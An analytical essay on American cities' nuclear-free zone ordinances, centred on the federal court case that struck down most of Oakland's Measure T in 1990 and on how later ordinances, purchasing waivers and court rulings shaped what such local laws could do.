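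Chicago's ban was harder to justify than Cambridge's. Cambridge could point to poisons that might drift into a residential neighbourhood. An engineer who designs a warhead component in a Chicago office does not endanger anyone nearby in that way, and if the component were radioactive, the Atomic Energy Act would apply. Chicago could have argued that weapons plants make a city a more likely target, but then a judge would have had to assess the risks of national defence policy, which the New York courts said a city could not do.

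By 1988, a University of Chicago Law Review article, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, had concluded that many recent ordinances were "unconstitutional intrusions on the federal power" over defence and foreign affairs. Some might still have been valid, and Chicago's was more likely to be valid than most because of its exemptions. But by November 1989 the city had not enforced the ordinance against anyone, so companies had little reason to challenge it.

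## The federal case against Oakland, 1988 to 1990

Unlike Chicago, Oakland had plenty of weapons work nearby, and its law did not exempt the federal government. On 8 November 1988, 57 percent of the city's voters approved Measure T, the Oakland Nuclear Free Zone Act, after a petition drive by the local Nuclear Free Oakland Campaign. Less than two years later, a federal judge struck down nearly all of the act.

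### Why Oakland was different

Supporters of the measure called Alameda County, whose seat is Oakland, a "hub of the nuclear weapons complex". The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy* lists facilities in the area that help explain the phrase. Oakland had a naval depot that stocked non-nuclear spare parts for nuclear weapons, and an Energy Department office that oversaw weapons design at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The naval air station in neighbouring Alameda was home to five nuclear-powered ships, including two aircraft carriers, and a shipyard to the north serviced nuclear-powered submarines.

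Measure T affected nearly all of this activity. It prohibited nuclear weapons work and nuclear reactors in the city, banned the storage of hazardous radioactive materials, and required notice before anyone moved such materials or weapons through the streets. It also barred the city from investing in or buying from weapons makers, unless there was no reasonable alternative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989). Other zones had some of these rules, but few had all of them.

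The ordinance's definitions made it even broader. A "nuclear weapon" included the means of transporting, guiding or propelling one, so on a literal reading a ship carrying a warhead was a nuclear weapon. A "reactor" was any device meant to release energy from non-explosive fission, which would include the power plants of the carriers at Alameda. The drafters evidently had these ships in mind, because the ordinance's findings listed reactors aboard Navy ships in San Francisco Bay among the threats to residents.

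The ordinance also counted secret research or evaluation as weapons work. Its definition of a "person" included government agencies, so the Energy Department's staff in Oakland could apparently have broken city law by doing their ordinary jobs once the two-year grace period ended.

In May 1989 Oakland notified the federal government that it would try to enforce the ordinance, which no other American zone had done. Most of the city's politicians had not supported Measure T. Weapons makers complained to Washington that the law could keep them from fulfilling their contracts.

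*The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, by law student Christina White Nevins, identifies the military presence around Oakland as the apparent motive for the federal lawsuit. The city's notice probably mattered too. Without it, the government would have been suing over a law that nobody had yet tried to apply, and it had ignored many such laws.

### The complaint

The Justice Department sued on 6 September 1989. It claimed in its complaint that states and cities had no authority over "any matter relating to the national defense", and that the ordinance seriously undermined the Navy's ability to supply, repair and maintain its ships throughout the Pacific. The government also feared that some federal installations might have to leave.

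The department's main constitutional claim was that Oakland had intruded on the war powers. It also argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave the federal government sole control of military and civilian atomic energy, and it cited the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act, a 1975 law under which the federal government sets national rules for moving dangerous goods. In its complaint, the department also alleged that the city was burdening interstate commerce, regulating federal property and requiring reports of information that a presidential order kept secret.

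Wilson Riles Jr., a city council member who had supported the measure from the start, thought the city was "on very firm ground with almost every part" of it. David Birman of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy believed that threatening to use nuclear weapons broke international law and that a city could therefore lawfully ban them, but he told The Christian Science Monitor that he was "not that optimistic" about persuading an American court.

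The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative group in Sacramento, filed a separate suit against the ban on contracts with weapons makers, which affected IBM among other companies. This suit raised a narrower question than the government's, because Oakland could have stopped buying IBM's products without interfering with any ship or truck.

### The ruling from the bench

The federal case went first to a Judge Henderson and then to John Vukasin, whom President Reagan had appointed. Both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. Vukasin heard their arguments on 27 April 1990 and ruled for the federal government that day, without a written opinion.

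The Los Angeles Times' *Oakland A-Weapons Ban 'Invalid'* reports that the judge found the law "invalid on its face", so the government did not have to wait for the city to enforce it against a particular base or company. He held that Oakland could not restrict the manufacture or storage of nuclear weapons or ban their transport on its streets. The city could still post anti-nuclear signs at its limits and stop investing its general and pension funds in US Treasury bonds.

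Vukasin said he would rule later, in writing, on whether the city could refuse to contract with weapons makers. Michael Shuman of the Center for Innovative Diplomacy wrote soon afterwards that the judge had already forced Oakland to resume such contracts. But the newspaper's account is probably right, since its reporter described the contracting issue as a separate suit that was still open.

The law's supporters expected to win on appeal. Riles complained that Judge Vukasin had not given the case enough thought. Steven Bloom, one of the ordinance's main authors, said Vukasin had ruled out of political expediency. But Bloom also saw some good in the lawsuits, because the government and the weapons industry could no longer ignore the movement. Chuck Johnson of Nuclear Free America saw no sign that the government would sue other zones, and pointed out that 170 would be "an awful lot to challenge".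 He thought the government wanted to discourage new laws by making an example of Oakland.

### The vote on Measure A

Alameda County was due to vote on Measure A, which would create a countywide nuclear-free zone, on 5 June. Nicole Moore, a co-director of the campaign for the measure, told the Los Angeles Times that she did not expect the Oakland ruling to have any impact. She was sure a higher court would overturn the ruling, because public safety had "always been a matter of local control".

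The measure lost by about two to one. Its opponents, whose donors included IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Hughes Aircraft, far outspent its supporters. The ruling may have turned some voters against the measure by suggesting that the county would have to pay to defend an invalid law. But it was probably not the main reason for such a heavy defeat, because the opposition already had more money and other effective arguments.

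If Measure A had passed, it would have been even harder to defend in court than Oakland's ordinance. A judge could hardly have called the effect on national defence incidental if the county had enforced its ban on weapons design against Livermore.

### The written order of August 1990

Vukasin's written opinion, dated 23 August, also struck down the ban on contracts. The Pacific Legal Foundation therefore got the result it wanted through the government's case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, later dated the judgment 24 August, perhaps because the clerk recorded it a day after the judge filed his opinion.

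| Provision of Measure T | Result | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nuclear weapons work | Struck down | War powers; Atomic Energy Act |
| Rules on moving weapons and radioactive materials | Struck down | War powers; Hazardous Materials Transportation Act |
| Ban on reactors | Struck down | Atomic Energy Act |
| Ban on contracts with, and investments in, weapons makers | Struck down | War powers |
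| Rule on investing in US Treasury securities | Survived | |
| Signs at the city limits | Survived | |

The treatment of the city's money does not seem to follow a principle. Oakland could refuse to lend to the federal government, which was ordering the weapons, but it could not refuse to buy office machines from a company, such as IBM, that helped make them. The government's ability to do without Oakland's loans does not explain the difference, because losing the city's orders would hardly have affected IBM and would have affected the Navy even less.

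The war powers ground was the broadest of the three, and the only one that Judge Vukasin applied to contracts and investments. He relied partly on *Tarble's Case*, a nineteenth-century dispute about a boy who had enlisted in the Army without his father's consent. The Supreme Court had held that no state official could interfere with the federal government's control of its armies, and Vukasin reasoned that a city could not impede national defence either. He cited the Civil War as a lesson that localities could not exempt themselves from national laws they disagreed with.

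That comparison fits some parts of Measure T better than others. A city that stops a weapons shipment is obstructing something the federal government has decided to do. But no national law required Oakland to buy computers from IBM, so the city was not exempting itself from any law by buying them from another company.

Vukasin had a more specific reason for rejecting the transport rules under the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act, which displaces local rules only if they are inconsistent with the federal ones or burden commerce too heavily. In 1990 the Department of Transportation formally concluded that Oakland's rules were inconsistent, and Vukasin cited its finding. The department was part of the government suing the city, but it also wrote the national rules and was well placed to judge whether a local rule conflicted with them. The act could not have invalidated the ban on making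 weapons inside a building.

Nevins complains that the judge's discussion of the Atomic Energy Act cited two cases and gave no facts to show that the ordinance regulated nuclear safety. She also points out that the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons in 1983. Oakland had also mentioned its economic well-being.

She is right that his explanation was thin, but he could easily have added detail from the ordinance. Unlike California, Oakland had based its case mainly on radiation. In the ordinance's findings, the city described weapons, reactors and radioactive materials as dangers to health and safety, and warned that routine handling of nuclear materials could expose residents to radioactivity.

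### A small interference and a substantial one

Vukasin thought the ordinance would interfere only slightly with the federal government and would not, by itself, pose an insurmountable risk to national security. That is difficult to reconcile with his conclusion that it would "clearly interfere with United States defense policy directly and substantially".

The contradiction Nevins identifies matters because of a 1976 Supreme Court decision, *DeCanas v. Bica*. The Court had refused to strike down a state law merely because it touched on immigration, a federal power. A law with a "purely speculative and indirect impact" could stand. The Massachusetts judges had used this test in 1985 to uphold Cambridge's ban on nerve gas research, and Oakland's lawyers relied on it too. If the interference in Oakland really was small, they had a good argument, and Vukasin could reject it only by finding that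 the effect was direct and substantial.

His statements would be consistent if he meant that the ordinance had a large effect on naval operations around San Francisco Bay and a small one on the security of the whole country. But by that standard, almost any rule that inconveniences a military base would count as substantial, including the Cambridge rule, which ended a contractor's work altogether.

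He seems to have relied mostly on the ordinance's breadth, calling it "so comprehensive, so complete, so all-encompassing" that it was bound to conflict with federal authority. He distinguished the Cambridge rule, which he saw as a relatively narrow health measure, from Oakland's law, which he said expressed "general disapproval of nuclear weapons" and was meant to change federal policy.

This explains why he treated the two cities differently, but breadth and purpose are poor measures of effect. A very broad law can have little effect if nobody enforces it, and a city that wants to change national policy may not be able to. The judge had little evidence of the law's effect because there had been no trial and the ban on weapons work was still in its grace period, which would have lasted until about November 1990. He therefore had to predict the effect, and did so largely from the law's text.

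The government could answer that the law's text was alarming enough because it let a city order federal agencies to stop work, whether or not it had yet delayed any trucks. That would be a good reason to strike down the law as it applied to federal agencies, but a weaker reason to strike down the ban on the city's own purchases.

### Could another court have upheld the law?

Nevins argues that the result depended largely on which approach Judge Vukasin chose. If he had followed the Massachusetts judges instead of the lower New York courts, he would have asked the government for strong evidence of a conflict.

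On that approach, she thinks, even an ordinance as broad as Oakland's might have survived. The bans on producing weapons and storing radioactive materials would not necessarily have hindered national defence, because the armed forces could do the work on their own bases, where a city ordinance could not apply. The transport rules mainly required advance notice and did not stop any shipment. Oakland had also given local reasons for the law, such as protecting health and the environment.

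Her point about the bases helps the city less than it seems to. The ordinance expressly covered government agencies, so to show that it would not affect the bases, Oakland's lawyers would have had to argue that part of their own law could not be enforced. A court might then have upheld the rest against private firms, but what remained would have been closer to Chicago's law than to the one Oakland's voters had passed.

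The notice requirement could also have been nearly as obstructive as a ban for nuclear weapons, although a company hauling medical isotopes might have complied easily. The ordinance called for the city to inform Oakland's citizens before anyone moved a nuclear weapon through their streets. A city cannot tell all its residents about a weapons convoy and keep it secret from anyone who might want to attack it. The Navy would not even say whether ships bound for Staten Island would carry nuclear weapons, so it was unlikely to announce when it was moving them by road.

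Nevins herself raises another difficulty. The Defense Department could have moved its nerve gas research out of Cambridge by renting a laboratory in another city, but Oakland lay among several naval bases, which would have been much harder to relocate. The Navy also regularly moved nuclear material through Oakland.

She hoped that the end of the Cold War might make judges more sympathetic, and cited in support a 1964 ruling that the federal government could not use its war powers to desegregate public schools in peacetime. The court was worried about the use of those powers outside military bases and without authorisation from Congress. Nuclear weapons are different, because Congress had been paying for them for decades. The government still had the authority to build them, even if better relations with the Soviet Union may have weakened the political case for doing so.

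Another argument came from three lawyers who had written an opinion on Marin County's ordinance in 1986. They doubted that nuclear weapons provided any "common defense", since their use could lead to mutual destruction. Nevins is sympathetic but sees why a court would reject this argument. To accept it, a judge would have to decide how the country should be defended, which would intrude on the federal government's choices even more than the ordinance did.

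A more receptive judge might therefore have upheld part of Measure T, most likely the rules on spending, which Nevins mostly leaves aside as too complex for her article. Johnson thought the appeals court would uphold at least those. It was "pretty hard to argue", he said, that a city could not decide how to spend its own money. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from Wisconsin in *Gould*, but there the state's boycott interfered with a federal system of penalties. Oakland's case involved no such system, so the judge had to rely on a general power over defence, which had little to do with the city's purchases of office supplies.

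### The appeal that nobody heard

After the April ruling, the city council decided to appeal, according to the Center for Innovative Diplomacy. By late September it had changed its mind. Nevins mentions the expense of such litigation. The council also had a political reason to stop, because most of the city's politicians had not wanted the law. Voters had passed Measure T without the council's support, but the council decided how much to spend defending it.

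The sponsors then tried to appeal on their own but failed because of a procedural mistake, which the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. City of Oakland, California* (1992) describes. Nuclear Free Oakland and Bloom had asked to become parties to the case, and nobody objected. Vukasin let them file a written argument in the meantime. On 26 March he set a date to hear argument from "the parties", without saying whether that included them. At the hearing in April he said he regarded the March order as a denial of their request.

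They could have appealed that denial immediately. They would have had a strong case, since the government later conceded that they had been entitled to join. Instead, they waited for the final judgment, and when the city gave up, they tried to appeal both the denial and the ruling on the ordinance.

The Ninth Circuit dismissed the sponsors' appeal for lack of jurisdiction. They could not appeal the judgment because they had never become parties, and it was too late to challenge the denial of their request to intervene. After the judgment, they could still have asked to intervene solely to appeal. The sponsors of an Arizona initiative had succeeded that way when their state declined to appeal, but Oakland's sponsors never made such a request.

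The Ninth Circuit never considered whether Measure T was constitutional, and its decision became a precedent about who may appeal. Later in 1992, the court cited it in *Oler v. William Maddox and San Mateo County* against a lawyer who wanted to appeal the dismissal of his former client's case. That left only Vukasin's opinion on nuclear-free zones. Other judges could find it persuasive but did not have to follow it, because a federal trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

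### Did a law have to be useless to be legal?

Shuman thought the movement's lawyers were partly to blame for the defeat. In the summer of 1990, before the written order appeared, he criticised them in the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin* for telling the court that Oakland's ordinance had only a "speculative and indirect" effect on national policy. He said the voters had passed it because they abhorred nuclear weapons and wanted the country to change course. Their lawyers had to argue that the law would do almost nothing towards that goal in order to win.

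He found the same problem in a case that a city had won. Baltimore had passed two ordinances requiring its employee pension systems to sell their holdings in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Maryland's highest court upheld them in *Board of Trustees of the Employees' Retirement System v. Mayor of Baltimore* on 1 September 1989, five days before the government sued Oakland. According to Shuman, the court decided that the ordinances did not violate the city's duty to invest pensions prudently, unduly burden interstate commerce or conflict with the federal sanctions law of 1986.

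Shuman welcomed the result but disliked the court's reliance on a finding that the effect on South Africa was "minimal and indirect". "Must every municipal foreign policy prove its irrelevance to be legal?" he asked. More than a hundred local governments had sold such investments, and he believed that together they had helped bring about the changes then under way in South Africa.

Shuman wanted an open defence of municipal foreign policy, and thought the main obstacle was *Zschernig v. Miller*, a Supreme Court decision from the late 1960s. Oregon had limited inheritance by foreigners whose countries did not give Americans similar rights. The Court struck down the law for interfering with foreign affairs, even though the law broke no particular federal statute. Shuman thought a conservative Supreme Court might overrule *Zschernig*, because the Constitution lists only a few limits on states'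 actions in foreign affairs, and conservative judges generally favoured states' rights and wanted courts to leave policy to elected officials.

Even if the Supreme Court had agreed with Shuman, most of Measure T would probably still have failed. Vukasin relied mainly on the war powers and two federal statutes. Shuman accepted that a city must obey specific national laws, so he would have struggled to defend the rules on reactors and transport. His approach might have protected the ban on contracts. It would have been more useful to cities boycotting companies in South Africa, because no federal programme depended on those companies' work.

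Being more honest would also have been risky for Oakland's lawyers, because they would have conceded one of Judge Vukasin's main points, that the ordinance was meant to change federal policy. Shuman could fairly reply that the lawyers lost anyway, and that Vukasin didn't believe them.

The two cases do not quite support his suspicion that a city could win by showing that its law had little effect. The Maryland judges thought Baltimore's ordinances had little effect and upheld them. Vukasin also thought Oakland's interference would be small, yet he struck down even its ban on investing in weapons makers, the part of the law most like Baltimore's ordinances.

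## What the ordinances did after 1990

Judge Vukasin's order applied only to Oakland, so other cities kept their nuclear-free zones, and several of those laws are still in force. Bans on weapons work had little effect in cities where no one did such work, but the purchasing rules applied whenever a city needed a radio or a car. Their effect depended on who checked the suppliers and how easily the council could make an exception.

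### Oakland's second ordinance

In March 1992 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal by Measure T's sponsors. On 30 June Oakland's council voted 9 to 0 for a new ordinance, meant to reaffirm the city's position "to the extent legally permissible". This time the council could write the law itself, and it exempted the federal and state governments, the Port of Oakland, the school district and the city's pension funds.

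| Subject | Measure T (1988) | Ordinance of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Covered | Exempt |
| Weapons work | Banned after two years | Allowed on federal or state land; needs a city permit elsewhere |
| Moving weapons and radioactive materials | Advance notice required | Set routes on city streets; the city asks federal agencies to use them |
| Contracts with weapons makers | Banned unless no reasonable alternative existed | Other companies get a 5 percent preference in sealed bids |
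| Investments in weapons makers | Banned | Banned, but the city may keep old holdings to avoid a large loss |
| Reactors | Banned | City must tell regulators that it objects |

The naval depot and the Energy Department office could continue operating. A private firm that made weapons parts on its own premises needed a permit from the city manager, who had to consider how close the site was to earthquake faults and homes, and how easily emergency crews could reach it. The manager could issue the permit only if the benefit to residents clearly outweighed the risk. These are ordinary planning questions, and a city could defend them in court more easily than a general disapproval of nuclear weapons. The council still made a moral case, writing in its findings that buying from weapons makers was an affront to "public morality".

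The purchasing rule became much weaker. If General Electric had offered to supply radios for $100,000, Measure T would have required the city to reject the offer if it had a reasonable alternative. Under the 1992 ordinance, a rival with no weapons work would win if its price was no more than about 5 percent higher, or $105,000. The council could also drop this preference if it would cost the city $10,000 or more, a limit that mattered more than the 5 percent on contracts above about $200,000. On a $10 million contract, the council could refuse to pay even 0.1 percent extra to avoid a weapons maker.

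The rule was stricter when the city had only one supplier in mind and did not ask for bids. The council then had to choose a company without weapons work unless it found no reasonable alternative or the alternative would cost an extra $10,000 or 5 percent, whichever was less.

Arcata, a small city in northern California, took a similar approach. Its nuclear-free zone law, which the council last amended in 2008, aims to "minimize" contracts with weapons makers, according to the City of Arcata's *Sanitation & Health*.

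Oakland's ban on investments is harder to reconcile with the 1990 ruling, which struck down nearly the same rule. The council may have thought the government was unlikely to sue again over a rule that did not affect any ship, truck or base.

### The trouble with police radios

Officials in Berkeley, next to Oakland, learned early that a purchasing ban creates a lot of work. Voters there approved a nuclear-free zone in 1986. The City of Berkeley's *Nuclear free contracts and investments* forbids contracts with anyone who knowingly works on nuclear weapons, unless the council decides that "no reasonable alternative exists". The council considers the law's purpose, the available alternatives and their cost, much as Takoma Park's council does.

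In the spring of 1988 the council waived the law to buy six police radios and parts from General Electric. Phil Kamlarz, the assistant city manager, told the Los Angeles Times that any large electronics company or major carmaker was "involved in the nuclear business in one way or another", and that checking companies' backgrounds was "a lot more staff work than anyone ever imagined". Kamlarz had some reason to stress the burden, since his staff had to do the checking, but Marin County's list of barred manufacturers supports his point that such a law covers many ordinary suppliers.

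Takoma Park may have had trouble with radios too. In 2002 its council passed an ordinance waiving the Nuclear-Free Zone Act. The City of Takoma Park's *Ordinance List and Disposition Table* does not name the product the waiver covered, but it was probably the police voice radios authorised in the next ordinance. It may instead have been the crime-scene equipment bought under the ordinance just before the waiver.

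Radios are hard to buy under such a law. Few companies make them, officers' safety depends on them, and new sets have to work with the equipment a department already has. A city may therefore have only one or two practical choices for a radio system, far fewer than it has for typewriters.

The 2002 waiver is the only one among Takoma Park's ordinances from the start of 2000 to mid-2007. In those years the council approved buying or leasing police vehicles six times. It also bought computers for police cars, a telephone system and, in 2007, more radios. One waiver in more than seven years might suggest that the city nearly always found an acceptable supplier.

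The table lists only ordinances, but the code now lets the council grant waivers by resolution, as it did for computers in 2012, so there may have been other waivers. The number could also be low because staff did not check suppliers and so did not discover that they needed a waiver. The 2007 radios may have come from a company with no weapons work, the council may have passed a separate resolution, or nobody may have raised the question.

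Berkeley later used a similar waiver test in a separate purchasing ban. In December 2019, staff proposed waiving that ban for contracts to rebuild a city-owned camp, a $60 million project that also relied on a federal disaster grant. The City of Berkeley's *Waiver of Ordinance No. 7650-N.S. for Berkeley Tuolumne Camp Contracts* (2019) shows the proposal on the council's consent calendar, the part of an agenda that councils usually approve in a single vote without discussion. Takoma Park's nuclear law has a similarly worded test but requires a public hearing for each waiver, so residents are much more likely to notice an exception there.

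### When nobody is watching

Several of the surviving laws require officials to revisit the subject every year. Oakland's council must hold a public hearing on how the ordinance is working two weeks after the city manager reports on it. According to the City of Chicago, the mayor's yearly report on enforcement is due on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The City of Berkeley's *Sanction and citizen empowerment* requires the city to review any weapons work there each year and decide whether it should continue. If the city decides it should not, it formally asks the company to stop, and the company has 30 days to appeal to the council.

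These duties are easy to neglect. Oakland's ordinance fines companies that do unauthorised weapons work or give the city false information, but it sets no penalty for a council that skips a hearing. Contractors have no reason to remind a city of a rule that might lose them a contract, so someone else outside city hall has to take an interest.

That seems to have happened in Oakland in 2013. Oakland Wiki's *Measure T*, a page on a local volunteer-written site, reports that the contractor chosen for the second phase of the Domain Awareness Center, a city surveillance project, turned out to be violating the law. The project was already controversial, so opponents of surveillance had a strong reason to look up a contractor's weapons work, unlike a purchasing clerk handling a routine order.

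The wiki also describes a form that companies must fill in before getting a contract. A company that doesn't fill it in counts as a weapons maker. This moves some of the work from the city's staff to its suppliers, although somebody still has to check whether the answers are true.

The page also lists other suppliers that supposedly break the law, including Harris, Hewlett-Packard and Motorola, which had a $16.7 million contract for radio services. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1992 ordinance does not forbid the city to buy from a weapons maker, so Motorola could have won its contract lawfully. If the council followed the cost limits strictly, it would have had to choose a rival only if the rival's price was within $10,000 of Motorola's.

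### Takoma Park ends its citizen committee

In 2005 Takoma Park gave a new task to the group of residents responsible for monitoring the city's purchases. The council expected trains carrying high-level nuclear waste to pass through the city on the way to a federal repository, perhaps within two years, and worried about accidents, terrorism and the effect of simply being near a shipment. On 26 September all the council members present voted for an amendment, published as the City of Takoma Park's *Adding Transportation of Radioactive Materials to Nuclear Free Zone Act* (2005).

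The amendment did not stop or delay any train. Its main practical provision required the committee to collect information about shipments and recommend ways to protect residents. This was legally cautious, since federal law would probably have preempted a ban on the shipments, but it made the amendment's practical effect depend entirely on the committee.

According to Takoma Park's city code, a 2021 ordinance repealed the section that created the committee. It also repealed a section headed "Notification", which probably contained the old duty to send copies of the law to world leaders. A measure before the council in January 2024 also dealt with removing the committee, perhaps to clear up remaining references to it. The code still lists limiting exposure to nuclear waste as a purpose, but it no longer gives anyone a task that would serve this purpose.

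Former committee members started a petition asking the council to bring the committee back. Beyond Nuclear, which supported them, feared that the city would weaken the law or stop complying with it once no residents were involved. The council had asked its attorney to reassign only the committee's "still relevant" tasks to city staff. The city answered that it remained nuclear-free and could follow the law by consulting Don't Bank on the Bomb, an international campaign's research on weapons makers and the institutions that finance them.

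The city had a reasonable point about the list. Seven volunteers in a small town were unlikely to trace the ownership of large arms companies better than full-time researchers, and the quality of the old committee's list would have depended on who was serving at the time. But a list doesn't show that a department is about to buy something. The committee's members had a reason to attend meetings and ask questions, so they might have found out.

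The critics' main example was that the city kept using SunTrust, and then Truist, even after the committee had suggested other banks. This shows that the city was reluctant to act on the committee's advice, and that the committee had little power, since the city was using those banks while the committee still existed. Reinstating the committee would again expose the council to embarrassment, which can be useful, but the council could still ignore its advice.

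In a July 2024 resolution, the Takoma Park council called on the United States to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, end the president's sole authority to launch them, and seek an agreement among nuclear-armed states to eliminate their arsenals. According to the city's summary, the resolution also opposed keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert and replacing the whole arsenal with enhanced weapons. None of these demands required the city to change what it bought or where it kept its money.

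### A boycott too small to matter

The courts later gave cities more freedom to make statements like that one. The main decision came from another dispute in Oakland. In the autumn of 1992, Alameda Newspapers bought the Oakland Tribune and dismissed more than 400 of its 600 employees. The unions called a boycott. In September 1993 the city council endorsed it, urged residents to join, cancelled the city's subscriptions (about 13) and stopped placing official advertisements, worth about $40,000 a year, in the paper.

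The company sued, arguing that federal labour law barred a city from taking sides. A trial judge agreed and ordered Oakland to restart the subscriptions. The city did not appeal, just as it had given up defending Measure T. But the newspaper workers' union could appeal without the city because, unlike Measure T's sponsors, it had become a party to the case before the final order.

In *Alameda Newspapers, Inc. v. City of Oakland* (1996), the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision. The judges treated the council's endorsement as political speech that bound nobody. They knew of no case in which a court had stopped a local government from making such a statement, even on foreign policy. The ruling strongly supports the legality of a resolution about nuclear weapons.

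The cancelled subscriptions were lawful for a different reason. Federal law overrides a city's actions in a labour dispute only if the city is regulating, and the judges thought Oakland was acting as an ordinary customer, and a "wholly insignificant" one. Its boycott was symbolic and had no real effect on the newspaper.

This reasoning gives only limited support to a ban on contracts with weapons makers. Oakland had boycotted one company during one dispute. The judges contrasted that with a general policy meant to influence how all employers behave, and a nuclear procurement ban is a general policy. They also left open what would happen if a city was a major customer for something that residents do not buy for themselves, such as garbage trucks, fire hoses or a police dispatch system. Police radios fit that description well. A city's defence would therefore be strongest when it refuses goods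 that anyone can buy, where its refusal would hardly affect the seller.

### When Congress has its own policy

In 2000 the Supreme Court considered a purchasing ban that was much more like the nuclear ones. Massachusetts had restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government had a record of human rights abuses. The law exempted medical supplies and cases where the state could not get comparable bids. In 1996, three months after the state acted, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma. A trade group sued, and the state lost in every court.

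In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, Justice David Souter wrote that Massachusetts's ban was an obstacle to what Congress wanted (main parts of the opinion reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). Congress had given the president the power to tighten or suspend sanctions on Burma, and he would have less to offer its rulers if Massachusetts kept up its own pressure whatever he decided. The ban also penalised business that Congress had deliberately chosen not to restrict, and it undermined the president's attempt to build a common strategy with other countries.

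Like *Gould*, the earlier case about Wisconsin's boycott of labour-law violators, *Crosby* depended on a particular federal statute. Congress has not passed a similar statute setting how much pressure to put on companies that make American nuclear weapons, so a city could argue that *Crosby* does not apply to its ordinance.

Massachusetts argued that Congress had known about the state's law and chosen not to forbid it, but the Court thought that this silence proved nothing. A city therefore cannot safely treat decades of federal tolerance as permission. Congress had also acted after Massachusetts did, so a valid purchasing ban can become invalid later. The Court also noted that it had never ruled on the boycotts of South Africa, so cities could not cite the survival of those boycotts as a precedent.

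### Recruiters and deportation flights

Cities are in a worse position when their laws target the federal government itself. In November 2008, voters in Arcata and neighbouring Eureka barred federal agents from recruiting anyone under 18 into the armed forces, with fines for recruiters who broke the rule. The measures did not apply to people outside the government, so a parent or a football coach could still encourage a teenager to enlist. The Justice Department sued the following month.

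The trial judge, Saundra Brown Armstrong, struck the laws down for four reasons, according to Courthouse News: the cities were trying to control the federal government directly, they treated it worse than others, their laws intruded on its power to recruit, and the laws conflicted with Congress's policy of supporting recruitment. In *United States v. City of Arcata* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision on the first two grounds alone. These two grounds make up the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which bars a state or city from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it "or those with whom it deals".

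The cities promised to enforce the measures only as far as federal law allowed, but the judges said that this promise could not make them valid. Nuclear-free zone ordinances have often relied on similar assurances, such as Takoma Park's disclaimer about the common defence. A disclaimer can affect how a judge reads an unclear law, but it is unlikely to make a law valid if its plain terms give orders to federal agents.

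Takoma Park's procurement ban gives no orders to the armed forces, but the phrase "those with whom it deals" puts the ban at risk, because the federal government deals with nuclear weapons makers. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. King County* (2024) makes that risk more serious. In 2019 the executive of King County, Washington, ordered that future leases at a county airport forbid companies to service charter flights carrying immigration detainees. All three companies that provided fuel and landing stairs soon stopped serving those flights, and the government had to move the flights to Yakima at greater cost.

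The judges found that the county was controlling whom the federal government could hire and was singling out the government's contractors. The county had argued that it was acting as the owner of an airport, not as a regulator. No court had ever accepted that defence in an intergovernmental immunity case. The judges said the county could not use it anyway, because it had acted out of objection to deportations, not to efficiently obtain something it needed or to solve a narrow business problem.

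A city that refuses to buy from weapons makers on moral grounds would have trouble with the same test. Its best reply is that its refusal would not have the same effect. The airport companies had to choose between their leases and the federal flights, which could not operate without the companies. General Electric could lose Takoma Park's business and still build everything the Pentagon ordered. The city could add that its law covers makers of any country's nuclear weapons, and so does not single out the United States. It is uncertain whether that would be enough. The Ninth Circuit's rulings are also not binding in Maryland, where Takoma Park is located.

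The newspaper and airport cases support Michael Shuman's complaint that a local policy had to be ineffective to be legal. Oakland's boycott was lawful largely because it made no difference to the Tribune. King County's order had an effect within weeks, which helped give the federal government standing to sue. A procurement ban in one small city is closer to the boycott because it has little effect, but its supporters have always hoped that enough cities would adopt bans to change that.

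### Old ordinances and a new treaty

In 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations. The United States did not join. American supporters of the treaty, organised as NuclearBan.US, saw that cities could use their old nuclear-free zones to declare that they were already following the treaty, even though they could not sign it.

Takoma Park's council unanimously declared the city compliant on 14 March 2018. NuclearBan.US (2018) called it the first American city to do so, and admitted that the vote was "more of a formality" because the city's existing law already did what was needed. The campaign's website also features Chicago and Jersey City, and NuclearBan.US's *Oakland, CA NFZ ordinance* reproduces a document from Oakland.

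Some of the campaign's claims may be unreliable. It put the number of American zones in the 1980s as high as 220, above the movement's own count of 170 in June 1990. It also said Chicago's ordinance complied with the treaty. The treaty prohibits everything to do with nuclear weapons, but the ordinance exempts the federal government's direct activities and lets the city buy from weapons makers.

The laws were still useful to the campaign. A council with an ordinance from the 1980s can endorse the treaty without adopting a new policy, and organisers can present their cause as something the city has long supported. This effect on public debate is documented but modest, and it doesn't show that the ordinances changed what the cities bought.

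### How much difference the laws made

There is little evidence about the ordinances' financial effects. Waivers and staff complaints show that the laws sometimes complicated a purchase, but not how often a city chose another company or how much more it paid. To find out, a researcher would have to compare bids and purchase records from before and after an ordinance, preferably with those of similar cities without one. Oakland's cost limits kept most individual decisions from costing the city much, which also limited how much a weapons maker could lose.

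Contractors took the stronger measures seriously enough to campaign against them. But Berkeley still bought General Electric's radios, and there is no evidence from these purchasing disputes that any company gave up weapons work to keep a city as a customer.

The boycott of South Africa is the usual example of local pressure that worked. More than 150 states and localities refused to buy from companies that did business there. Gillman and colleagues call the boycott perhaps the most meaningful local action on foreign policy, and describe nuclear-free zones as "largely symbolic". They suggest Massachusetts' Burma law may have achieved its main purpose by drawing the federal government's attention to the issue, even though the Supreme Court struck it down.

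A nuclear boycott was less likely to succeed than the South Africa boycott, even if as many states and cities joined. A company with a small business in South Africa could leave the country to protect its sales to American states and cities. But the federal government was often a far more valuable customer to a maker of missile guidance systems than every nuclear-free zone combined, so it made sense for the company to keep the weapons contract and give up its city contracts.

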